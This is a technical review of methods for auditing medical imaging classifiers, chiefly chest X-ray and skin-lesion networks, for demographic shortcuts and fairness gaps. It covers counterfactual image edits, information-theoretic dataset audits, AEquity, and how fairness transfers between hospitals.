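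Once the specialist has identified a shortcut, the auditor finds the direction in the network's features that separates images with it from images without it. Projecting new images onto this direction ranks them by how likely they are to contain the shortcut. This ranking uncovered rulers and pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed. The developer can then retrain the network with a penalty for using the direction, or remove the direction's contribution when the network makes a prediction. In one CheXpert experiment, the researchers brightened some X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. After a correction that acts only on affected images, accuracy was 81% on clean test images and 76% on test images with artificial brightening in every class.

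Pahde and colleagues tested only artefacts, such as plasters on the skin, rulers, pacemakers, timestamps and brightness, not demographic attributes. Their search may suit demographics poorly because it looks for outliers, and they warn that a dominant shortcut may not stand out as one. Women, for example, make up a large part of most datasets and are unlikely to form a small, unusual group. The brightness shortcut was easy to find when the researchers grouped heat maps but hard to see when they grouped the network's features, while rulers were easier to find from the features. An auditor could compare the recorded age, sex and race of the patients in each group, without needing a specialist to see those attributes in the images, but the researchers did not test this.

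### Editing the patient's apparent sex, age or race

Counterfactual images give more direct evidence than heat maps because researchers change the input and measure the network's response. In one method, software looks for the smallest realistic edit that changes the network's diagnosis, and experts examine what changed. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* applies this method to images of the retina. According to the review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, Lang and colleagues (2024) built a related tool, StylEx, for chest X-rays and photographs of the eye. It automatically finds and displays the visual features that most affect a classifier, including one that predicts demographic attributes, so that experts can suggest explanations. The review notes that StylEx was not designed to establish causes.

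In the other approach, which suits an audit of a known attribute, the software changes only the attribute and the auditor records whether the diagnosis moves. *AI alignment in medical imaging* gives the condition that a network must meet:

E[ŷ | do(A = a), Z = z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), Z = z]

Here ŷ is the prediction, A is the attribute, Z is everything else about the patient, and "do" means that the auditor sets the attribute instead of observing it. To approximate this, *AI alignment in medical imaging* compresses an X-ray into a code, removes information about sex or race from the code, and has an image generator rebuild the X-ray with the attribute set to another value. A statistical test then compares the network's predictions on the two versions.

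The test detected about 96% of strongly biased networks on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but it also flagged about 15% of the least biased ones. If 20 of 100 networks were strongly biased and the other 80 were like the least biased group, the test would flag about 19 of the 20 and 12 of the 80, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. A significant result is also weak evidence of a large shift in the predictions, because with thousands of paired images even a trivial shift becomes significant.

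*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of the effect. Its generator treats an X-ray as determined by the patient's sex, age, race, lung size and effusion, along with a remainder specific to the individual. It infers the remainder from the real image, then rebuilds the image with sex and age changed. It makes 16 versions for each patient, one for each sex at each of eight ages from 20 to 90.

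They tested it on networks that detect effusion and have known biases, introduced either by adding a fixed amount to every woman's score or by skewing the training data by sex or age. The table shows the loss (higher means worse predictions) on a CheXpert test set in which sex, age and disease were unrelated.

| Network | Loss on original images | Average loss on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.444 | 0.594 |
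| Women's scores raised by 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| Women's scores raised by 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 |
| Women's scores raised by 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 |
| Strongest sex skew in training | 0.443 | 0.699 |
| Strongest age skew in training | 0.512 | 0.758 |

The loss on edited images rose with the sex skew and with each of the two smaller changes to women's scores, while the loss on original images barely changed. The researchers also propose measures that need no diagnoses, which would help a hospital whose records are unreliable. One is the flip rate, the share of edits that change the network's yes-or-no decision. They validated these measures partly by showing that they correlate strongly with gaps in AUROC between groups, but this is a weak test because those gaps miss a uniform shift in one group's scores.

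Edited images can also help with small groups. If only 50 of 5,000 test patients belong to a group, an auditor normally has 50 images from which to estimate the network's average score for that group. With a generator that edits other patients' images to resemble that group, the auditor can use all 5,000 patients. This would cut the standard error to a tenth if the generator were perfect and added no noise. Inaccurate edits would bias the estimate, even if its standard error were small.

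Even a perfect edit would establish only that the network relies on the attribute, not that the reliance is harmful.

### When the edit changes more than the attribute

The change in a network's score after an edit has at least three possible parts:

change in score = response to the attribute + response to altered signs of disease + response to flaws in the edited image

In the heart failure example, age shifts the log-odds of the network that uses it by 1.79. Suppose a generator has learned from its training images that older patients tend to have larger hearts. When it makes an old patient look young, it also shrinks the heart slightly, which lowers the log-odds of disease by 1. The score then falls by 2.79 for the network that uses age and by 1 for the network that ignores it. A fall of 1 would lower an estimate of 62% to 38%, reversing the decision at a threshold of 50%. Because the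 auditor sees only the total change in each score, they would conclude that the second network relies on age, when it had responded correctly to a smaller heart.

An edit can also change too little. X-rays carry the signal for race in many forms, so a generator that changed only the obvious differences could leave in place the cue a network actually uses, and the network would look unbiased.

The results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such problems could be large. When they trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, the ordinary network's flip rate was 14.3%. The rate was 17.4% for the network with the strongest age skew and 15.8% for the one with the strongest sex skew, although that skew had multiplied the odds ratio between sex and effusion in the training data by about 400. Half of the edits keep the patient's own sex, which dilutes the effect of a sex skew. Even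 so, most of the measured flips occurred without any planted bias. The ordinary network may already have relied on age and sex, or the edits may have altered signs of disease or image quality, and the flip rate cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers say auditors should validate the generator and use the measures alongside ordinary external tests.

Auditors have several ways to check a generator, each of which addresses part of the problem:

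- **A control edit.** The auditor has the generator rebuild the image without changing the attribute. Any change in the prediction then comes from the rebuilding. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compares original, edited and control images in this spirit, though for view position and not for a demographic attribute. A control edit can't reveal changes to the disease that occur only when the attribute changes.
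- **Holding the disease fixed.** Ibrahim and colleagues tell the generator to keep the effusion label the same. A label of "present" covers both small and large effusions, so the severity could still change, as could signs of other diseases.
- **A second generator.** The same study of view position uses an independent generator to audit networks that developers had trained on edited images. Otherwise a network might do well only because it had learned the habits of one generator. Two generators trained on similar data could still share an error.
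- **Independent readings.** Radiologists who don't know which image is the original can judge whether the disease looks the same. They can't judge whether the apparent race has changed, so a separate network has to check that.

The method in *AI alignment in medical imaging* has the problem because of its design. It assumes that an image is made from the attribute and other factors independent of it, and it trains the code to contain as little information about the attribute as possible. As with gradient reversal, this can also remove signs of disease, which the generator may then replace with whatever is typical of the new group. This could explain some of the 15% of alarms among the least biased networks, although those networks may also have had a slight real bias.

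Comparison with real patients is the most demanding check. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes a generator that creates X-rays for combinations of age, sex and race, including some that its developers withheld from training. The developers use the synthetic images to audit classifiers on rare groups, and they set aside as a reference 28,174 real images from MIMIC-CXR that were not used to train or select any model. An auditor can use such a reference to check whether a classifier makes the same errors on synthetic and real patients of the same group. The rarest groups have the most to gain from synthetic images, but they also have the fewest real images for comparison.

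## Can the training data be audited before a model is trained?

Shortcut testing, heat maps and edited images all require a trained network. By then the data have been chosen, and the test images often have the same skews. An auditor could instead examine the dataset before training, and the results would apply to any model later trained on it. A network can learn to use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute helps to predict the diagnosis and can be inferred from the image. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) call these conditions utility and detectability, and measure both in information-theoretic units.

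### Utility: how much the attribute says about the diagnosis

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the diagnosis Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a disease that affects a share p of patients, the entropy of the diagnosis is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when every patient has the same diagnosis. H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis that remains once the attribute is known.

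Suppose half the patients in a dataset are men, and 70% of the men and 30% of the women have the disease. The overall rate is 50%, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis, H(Y), is 1 bit. Within each sex, the uncertainty is 0.88 bits. Utility is the difference, about 0.12 bits. An auditor can calculate it from the patient records without looking at the images.

The table applies the formula to some of the skews given earlier, assuming for simplicity that the two groups are equally large.

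| Skew | Rates in the two groups | Utility in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, sex and effusion (Müller and Berens) | 95% and 5% | 0.71 |
| Worked example | 70% and 30% | 0.12 |
| "No Finding" in CheXpert, ages 18–40 and over 80 | 20.5% and 3.7% | 0.05 |
| Effusion in MIMIC-CXR, 60 or older and under 60 | 29.8% and 17.2% | 0.02 |
| Any disease in MIMIC-CXR, White and non-White | 70.9% and 62.7% | 0.005 |
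| Any disease in MIMIC-CXR, men and women | 70.8% and 67.1% | 0.001 |

Utility is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in rates, so a value that looks negligible can correspond to a considerable skew. Pavlak and colleagues also rescale utility to account for the entropy of the variables and for chance agreement, which makes it easier to compare an attribute with two categories to one with many.

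### Detectability: how much the image says about the attribute

1. The auditor splits the dataset into parts, typically three.
2. The auditor trains a network to predict the attribute from the images in all parts but one, and applies it to the part left out. After each part has had its turn, every image has a prediction Â from a network that never trained on it.
3. The auditor calculates how much the predictions reveal about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis:

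   CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

4. The auditor shuffles the attribute values between similar cases, which keeps their link with the diagnosis but breaks any other link with the predictions, and repeats the calculation many times. The attribute counts as detectable if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

Pavlak and colleagues showed why the third step is needed by inventing an artefact. They used 7,387 close-up photographs of skin lesions from the HAM10000 collection. Without changing any image, they recorded the artefact as present in some of them, more often when the lesion was malignant. Networks trained to detect the artefact performed well above chance once its link with malignancy was strong enough, because they had learned to recognise malignancy. If 70% of malignant and 30% of benign images were labelled as having the artefact, and the classes were equally large,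 a perfect detector of malignancy would detect the artefact with an AUROC of 0.70. After conditioning on the diagnosis, the measured information about the artefact was indistinguishable from zero.

Conditioning only slightly reduced the test's sensitivity to real artefacts. When the researchers added noise too faint for people to see, the test still detected it at a noise level where the network's AUROC was only 0.71.

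Conditioning on the diagnosis, though, hides the most dangerous attributes, those that predict it almost perfectly. Jabbour and colleagues built a training set in which every woman had heart failure and no man did, so sex had the highest possible utility. But patients with the same diagnosis were all the same sex, so the conditional detectability of sex would have been zero. Under the strongest sex skew that Achara and colleagues introduced into chest X-rays, with effusion in 99.5% of the women's images and 0.5% of the men's, it would be at most 0.05 bits. An auditor who looks only for attributes that score high on both measures could therefore miss a near-perfect shortcut, and should investigate any attribute with very high utility, whatever its detectability.

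### Worst-case test sets

To learn whether the two measures predict harm, Pavlak and colleagues added real artefacts, such as image compression, to images and trained networks to recognise malignancy. They then tested the networks on images with the correlation reversed, so that every benign image had the artefact and no malignant one did. When the artefact was heavy compression, AUROC fell rapidly below 0.5 as utility rose.

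These reversed sets are cleaner than those built by selecting patients, because software adds the artefact and the same lesion can appear with and without it, leaving the signs of disease identical. Researchers cannot change a patient's sex or age that way, as the problems with edited images show.

The researchers tried 36 combinations of artefact and strength of correlation, and the permutation test correctly classed 32 as detectable. The other four involved very mild compression, which had almost no effect on the networks. Utility correlated with the loss of performance. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to reduce performance more, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This is good evidence that the method works for artificial marks, but these are simpler than the diffuse signals of age, sex or race.

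Among the attributes recorded for HAM10000, the audit ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and surgical ink. Pavlak and colleagues left age and sex out of this ranking because both are clinically relevant to skin cancer. Excluding them is reasonable in a search for artefacts, but they are two of the attributes that a demographic audit is meant to examine.

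### Year and image size ahead of sex and skin colour

The preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. Three of its eight authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and an FDA research programme partly funded a fourth. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives the same leading attributes as the preprint, so that part of the result seems not to have changed. Neither article describes the audit as a regulatory requirement.

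Drenkow and colleagues took their images from ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, and excluded those with missing attributes. Each diagnosis was either malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
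| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height and width are those of the original file. Every image was the same size when it was fed to a network, so the network must have learned something that correlates with the original dimensions, probably the camera or the clinic. In an example from ICT&health, one clinic treats mostly patients at high risk of skin cancer, another is a general practice, and they use different cameras. Image quality then predicts cancer, but this stops working when someone uses the model with a smartphone.

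An audit of only protected groups would have checked age, sex and skin colour and missed the top three attributes. It could also have misread the cause of any gap it found. If older patients attended the high-risk clinic more often, a network that relied on the camera would make different errors by age without responding to age itself. Similarly, chest drains accounted for most of a gap between men and women in Olesen and colleagues' study.

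Age deserves more attention than its rank alone would justify. Its utility is two-thirds that of the year, and it scores lower mainly on detectability, which Drenkow and colleagues measured with 18 five-year bands. A network that can't identify a patient's five-year band may still tell young skin from old, which could be enough for a shortcut. The ranking also can't be applied to chest X-rays, which neither study audited. Networks detect sex and race in chest X-rays far more easily than you would expect from this table, and the skews by age are large.

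To estimate how much performance a network could lose at a given utility, Drenkow and colleagues planted a fully visible mark with the same utility as a real attribute and tested the network on data with the correlation reversed. At the utilities in the table, AUROC fell by up to about 0.2, which they call an approximate upper bound. The test is severe. With equal numbers of malignant and benign images, a mark with a utility of 0.05 bits agrees with the diagnosis in about 63% of training images but in none of the reversed test images. A hospital where the correlation merely disappeared would see a smaller loss. However, the bound covers one attribute at a time, and a network that used several could lose more.

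G-AUDIT also handles the diagnosis differently from the earlier method. The auditor trains one attribute network on malignant images and another on benign ones, pools their predictions, and measures the ordinary mutual information between Â and A instead of using the conditional formula. Pooling lets some of the information that the diagnosis carries about the attribute back into the measurement. Suppose sex left no trace in the images in the 70% and 30% example. The network for sick patients would guess "man" every time and the one for healthy patients "woman", so the pooled guesses would repeat the diagnosis and carry 0.12 bits about sex. This added information can't exceed the attribute's utility, so it can't explain detectabilities near 0.9 in the skin data. It matters more when utility is high and detectability is low.

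### What the scores leave out

An auditor can check only the attributes that were recorded. Cajas and colleagues note that sensitive attributes may be missing or may be imperfect proxies, and that their own grouping of MIMIC-CXR patients into White and non-White may hide patterns specific to one racial group. Merging groups can even erase an attribute's utility, meaning its association with the diagnosis. If a disease affects 30% of White patients, and 20% and 40% of two equally large non-White groups, the combined non-White rate is also 30%, and "White or non-White" appears unrelated to the diagnosis. Leaving out patients with missing values is also risky, because missingness may be informative. In the intensive-care records that Drenkow and colleagues audited, missing measurements made up a large share of the most detectable attributes.

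Both methods examine one attribute at a time, so they can miss correlations that depend on a combination of attributes. Suppose a disease affects 70% of young men and old women but 30% of old men and young women, with all four groups equally large. Half of each sex and half of each age group are sick, so age and sex each have zero utility alone, but together they have 0.12 bits. An auditor could treat each combination as a separate attribute, but the number of combinations grows quickly, leaving few patients in each. Examining attributes one at a time also doesn't remove confounding. For example, race may have utility in CheXpert partly because Black patients in that dataset are younger.

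Pavlak and colleagues' calculation of detectability assumes that the diagnosis affects the image, in which case conditioning on the diagnosis is right. But a chest X-ray label usually comes from a radiologist's report on the image. If a radiologist recorded faint shadows as pneumonia only in older patients, all the X-rays labelled "pneumonia" that had faint shadows would come from older patients. An auditor who conditioned on the label would then find that faint shadows predicted age, even if they were equally common at all ages. Drenkow and colleagues advise against conditioning where the label follows from the data, but not conditioning brings back the problem of the non-existent artefact. They ran the calculation with and without conditioning on 5,201 extracts from medical records, where the causal direction was unclear, and found fairly small differences. An auditor of X-rays could do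 the same and distrust any attribute whose score changed a lot.

A high score is only a hypothesis about how a future model will behave. Drenkow and colleagues compared detectability with what a probe could recover from a trained model, using intensive-care records of 34,386 patients, and found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the type of attribute predictor. Detectability therefore predicted what the model would encode, but a model can encode an attribute without relying on it, and the strength of a correlation is a poor guide on its own, as Brown and colleagues found with acne and age. The scores also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate sign. Age would score high for heart failure even in a dataset where it reflected only biology, and someone with clinical knowledge would have to decide whether a model should use it.

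### Low utility and unequal accuracy

Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in ISIC 2019, meaning malignant lesions were about equally common at every skin colour in the audited images. A network trained on these images could still diagnose some patients less accurately than others. If 95% of the images showed light skin and 5% dark skin, with the same share of malignant lesions in both, utility would be zero, but the network would have few examples of cancer on dark skin to learn from.

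Faulty labels can also make an audit falsely reassuring. Suppose 45% of group A and 60% of group B are sick, but doctors miss a quarter of the sick patients in group B. The records then show 45% of each group as sick, so utility is zero. But a network trained on these records may learn to miss the same patients.

A model can also pick up demographic differences indirectly, through other attributes. In two of the three tasks on medical records, which concerned language that stigmatises patients, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. But the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore treat demographic groups differently, even if race or sex added little by itself.

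### Comparing how hard each group is to learn

AEquity is a method for detecting this kind of imbalance. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. They start with a small sample, which in their X-ray study was 512 Black and 512 White patients. They pass the images through an existing encoder and use the output to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They train it on growing numbers of patients from one group. The reconstruction error falls as the sample grows, and they use the shape of that curve to estimate how many samples the group requires. The group's score is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a group that scores 1 higher than another requires twice as many samples.

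The auditor calculates the score for each group with a given diagnosis and for the groups combined. If combining them doesn't raise the score, the advice is to collect equal numbers from both. If combining them does raise the score, one group is probably more varied, and the developer should collect more data from that group.

Gulamali and colleagues followed this advice to collect up to 30,000 samples, then compared networks trained on those samples with networks trained on data collected without it. They report that the gaps in AUROC between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, though the results for the AUROCs themselves were less uniform.

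| Finding | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The network clearly improved for Black patients in the first three rows. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the network got worse for White patients, and for consolidation it got worse for everyone.

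These networks were also weak, with an AUROC of only 0.64 for pleural effusion. A vision transformer reached 0.92 but gained little from the method. For four of the nine findings, the recommended mix of patients was the original one, so nothing changed. The largest racial gap, for collapsed lung, narrowed from 0.074 to 0.070, while AUROC fell slightly in both groups. Pneumonia was the exception, with AUROC rising from 0.771 to 0.784 for Black patients and staying the same for White patients.

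AEquity may be more useful for choosing what a model should predict. An earlier study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that using predicted health care costs to measure need underestimates the needs of Black patients. The cost predictions are equally accurate for Black and White patients, so comparing accuracy between groups would miss this fault. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the AEquity scores of Black and White patients differed by 0.47, equivalent to about a 1.4-fold difference in sample size. When the researchers defined risk by the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was no longer significant. They did not try this on chest X-rays because they lacked better labels to compare.

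The rules for acting on the scores need more work. In a national health survey, the estimated scores for predicting death within five years were 7.0 for White patients, 6.6 for Black patients and 7.0 for both combined. The published procedure is to collect more data from the group with the higher score, which here means White patients. Gulamali and colleagues instead prioritised Black patients, following a recommendation in a different passage to prioritise the disadvantaged group, and the gap in AUROC shrank.

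AEquity also doesn't measure whether race is correlated with the diagnosis. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input, not to diagnose, so a group could score high because its X-rays came from many scanners. Two groups could have identical scores even if the disease were three times as common in one of them, and a network trained on that dataset could learn to use group membership as a shortcut.

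## Does a model that is fair at one hospital stay fair at the next?

An audit gives a result for one set of patients. Hospitals often buy models that developers trained and tested on patients elsewhere, so they need to know whether the result will hold for their own. Yang and colleagues tested this by training 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and running them on five other collections: CheXpert, NIH and SIIM (both from Bethesda), PadChest from Alicante in Spain, and VinDr from Hanoi.

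### 3,456 models from one hospital

The networks covered four labels ("No Finding", pleural effusion, collapsed lung and enlarged heart) and four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race). For each pairing, the researchers used six training methods, 12 random choices of settings such as the learning rate, and three random starting points. The methods were:

- ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all images;
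- ReSample, which draws images so that every group appears equally often;
- GroupDRO, which gives the most weight to the group with the worst results so far;
- DANN, which uses gradient reversal to hide the attribute from the encoder's features;
- CDANN, which does the same among patients with the same diagnosis;
- MA, which averages the network's adjustable numbers over many training steps.

The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients whom the network labelled healthy. For age, the researchers compared patients over 80 with those aged 18 to 40. Ordinary networks had gaps for all four attributes, and the largest was 30 percentage points, by age. In separate networks for other kinds of image, the gaps were below 2 points on skin photographs, but 43 points by age and 3 by sex on photographs of the retina.

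### Stronger encoding went with larger gaps

Yang and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a probe to predict the attribute, and compared the probe's AUROC with the fairness gap. They left out networks with a diagnostic AUROC below 0.7.

| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
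| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

The p-values imply that each correlation rests on roughly 24 to 34 networks, not on thousands.

If networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it more strongly should have larger gaps, so the correlations support the idea that networks rely on age. They don't prove it, because the networks also differed in their training settings, and a setting can affect the encoding of age and the gap separately. For example, a higher learning rate might make a network pick up more anatomical detail, which makes age easier to read, and fit one age group's faulty labels more closely, which widens the gap. The correlation would then be strong even if no diagnosis depended on age.

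In the comparison of training methods, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between age groups when detecting an enlarged heart. DANN, which is designed to hide age, closed the gap with a similar AUROC. GroupDRO also did so, though it isn't designed to hide age, so closing the gap doesn't show what caused it.

### Equal error rates can make the probabilities worse

Yang and colleagues call a network "locally optimal" if no other network that performs at least as well has a smaller gap on Boston patients. Several training methods produced networks with small gaps and almost no loss of AUROC.

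A model is well calibrated if, among patients it assigns a 30% risk, about 30% have the condition. To measure calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bands, compare the average prediction in each band with the share of patients who have the condition, and average the differences. For "No Finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Fairer networks also had lower average precision and F1 scores.

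The example in the first section showed the same conflict. At the training hospital, the heart failure network that ignores age has equal error rates across age groups but gives both groups the wrong risks. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness for this reason. A doctor who reads the probability needs it to be calibrated, but a hospital that acts only on a yes-or-no flag may care more about error rates.

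### Accuracy carried over, but fairness often did not

Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC on the other collections, for every combination of label and attribute. Their ranking therefore largely held, though their accuracy may have changed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that all six models it examined did somewhat worse on outside data, and the largest drop was often in the share of healthy patients correctly cleared.

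Fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the fairness gap in Boston predicted the gap elsewhere almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lung, with sex and race considered together, the correlation was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

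Arithmetic alone can produce a negative correlation between the gaps at two hospitals if researchers compare only the size of each gap and ignore which sex it disadvantages. Suppose that moving to a new hospital lowers the miss rate for women by 5 percentage points and leaves the rate for men unchanged. A network that had equal miss rates for both sexes now has a gap of 5 points, while one whose miss rate was 5 points higher for women now has none.

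Yang and colleagues also split the change in a gap into its parts:

new gap = old gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

One network was trained at Stanford to predict "No Finding" and then tested in Boston. At Stanford, the share of sick patients it passed as healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between women and men. In Boston, that share rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

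One weakness of the 16 correlations is that the researchers merged the five outside collections into one test set. Based on the collections' sizes, NIH images make up about 39% of the merged images of patients aged 18 to 40 but only about 1% of those of patients over 80. Part of an age gap in the merged set could therefore come from differences between hospitals. The results for race avoid this problem because CheXpert is the only one of the five collections that records race.

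### What changes between hospitals

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes in the mix of patients, the images, and the labels. Labels can change because disease rates differ or because doctors record diagnoses differently.

The link between an attribute and a disease can vary considerably. The odds ratios below use disease rates from *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), the preprint of Yang and colleagues' study.

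| Finding | Groups compared | Odds ratio, Boston | Odds ratio, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Over 80 and 18–40 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Collapsed lung | 18–40 and over 80 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Enlarged heart | Black and White | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Effusion | White and Black | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Yet different disease rates alone don't change a gap in error rates between groups. According to Schrouff and colleagues, the gap stays the same if the threshold is fixed and images from patients of the same group with the same diagnosis follow the same pattern at both hospitals. The model then misses the same share of each group's sick patients at both. The heart failure network that uses age would miss 54% of sick younger patients and 21% of sick older ones at either hospital, and only its calibration would change.

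Disease rates can still affect the gap if someone adjusts the threshold to account for them. Lowering that network's threshold from 50% to 20% would reduce the shares missed to 28% and 7%, shrinking the gap from 33 points to 21 with no change to the network. Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, so their results may differ from those at a hospital that keeps the developer's threshold.

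Changes in the images can create a gap in miss rates between groups even when a model ignores the attribute. Suppose younger patients with heart failure come to the second hospital earlier in the disease, when the signs are fainter, so the average evidence in their images is +1 instead of +2. The network that ignores age missed 33% of sick patients in both groups at the first hospital. At the second, it misses 52% of the younger ones and 33% of the older ones. An auditor at the first hospital could have shown that the network didn't rely on age without predicting this gap.

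Calibration depends on how patients reach the hospital. Pfohl and colleagues consider what happens when a model that gives correct probabilities for every group has learned from only a selected part of the patients it will serve. If selection depends only on group membership or only on what the image shows, the probabilities stay correct. If it depends only on whether patients have the disease, a given score still corresponds to the same risk in every group, but that risk differs from the predicted one. If it depends on both disease and group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. Selection at the heart clinic depends on both, because doctors refer younger patients there only if they have alarming symptoms.

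In practice, several changes occur together. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the network's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The Colombian patients were older, and three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even after accounting for age and sex. The images also differed, even among similar patients with the same diagnosis. Among women over 65 with one common growth, for example, the typical US case had three photographs and the typical Colombian case had five.

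Yang and colleagues also found significant differences of every kind they tested for. When they balanced the test set by age, race and disease rate, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained, so differences in disease rates did not fully explain them.

### Choosing a model for a hospital nobody has tested

A developer who cannot get data from a future customer has to choose a model using the data at hand. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for doing this. They kept only networks whose AUROC was within 5% of the best ordinary network's. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen network's gap at the new site exceeded the smallest gap any of the networks had there. They did this in 42 settings, this time keeping the five outside collections separate.

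Choosing the network whose features encoded the least information about the attribute gave smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. This held whether the researchers measured encoding by the probe's accuracy or by its AUROC. DANN did best among the training methods. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes methods that hide the attribute as slightly better than methods such as GroupDRO.

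The least-encoding rule is a reasonable default, but it is far from dependable, and the p-values make its advantage look more certain than it is. The article reports p = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for choosing by the probe's accuracy rather than by the smallest gap. With 42 values for each rule, the test could not give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, even if every value for one rule were smaller than every value for the other. The researchers probably applied it to 1,000 random resamples of the data for each rule, in which case the p-value shrinks as the number of resamples grows. If so, the least-encoding rule had the smaller average gap in about 76% of random pairs of resamples when they used the probe's accuracy, and in about 59% when they used its AUROC.

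Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, offer a theoretical reason why the least-encoding rule might work mainly at new sites. They prove that if future patients resemble the training patients, removing information about an attribute that an ordinary network would have used always discards something useful for the diagnosis. Removing it can be harmless only if the patients differ, for instance because the link between attribute and disease has disappeared. The rule therefore assumes that the link will weaken at the next hospital. By the odds ratios above, that assumption would have held for effusion and age in a move from Boston to Stanford, but not for an enlarged heart and race.

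### Later studies and newer kinds of model

The 2026 study *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* used the same threshold at every hospital to test its classifiers, some of which were built on foundation models. The training data included images from every hospital in the table, but the gap in false alarms between the sexes still varied by hospital.

| Collection | Classifiers with a significant difference between the sexes in false alarms |
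|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 93 of 117 |
| CheXpert | 55 of 117 |
| PadChest | 46 of 54 |
| VinDr | 36 of 90 |
| NIH | 0 of 54 |

The NIH test set had only 2,797 patients, so small differences there could have gone undetected. But the table is evidence against the idea that training a model on data from many hospitals is enough to make it equally fair at all of them.

Askari and Golnari trained new heads on the same frozen encoders for CheXpert and for the NIH collection. In CheXpert, the heads labelled sick men and sick women "No Finding" at nearly the same rate, but in the NIH data the rate was 1 to 4 points higher for women. The patterns by age also differed, and the researchers chose not to combine the two sets of results.

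Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with written reports, and users can ask them about a disease in words. They are not trained on diagnostic labels, so they might inherit less bias from labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one such model, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections. In Boston it missed disease more often in women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and the study reports consistent disparities at Stanford, at the NIH and in Hanoi, so some gaps persist from one hospital to the next. On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero also had larger gaps than the average of three radiologists reading the same images, which suggests that the gaps did not arise only because disease was harder to see in some groups.

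In PadChest, CheXzero's miss rates for patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 differed by more than 20 percentage points for 45 of 48 findings. Some of these figures are based on very few patients. The gap was 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, which appeared in 163 images. If the ages of those patients matched the rest of the collection, about 14 of the images came from the younger group.

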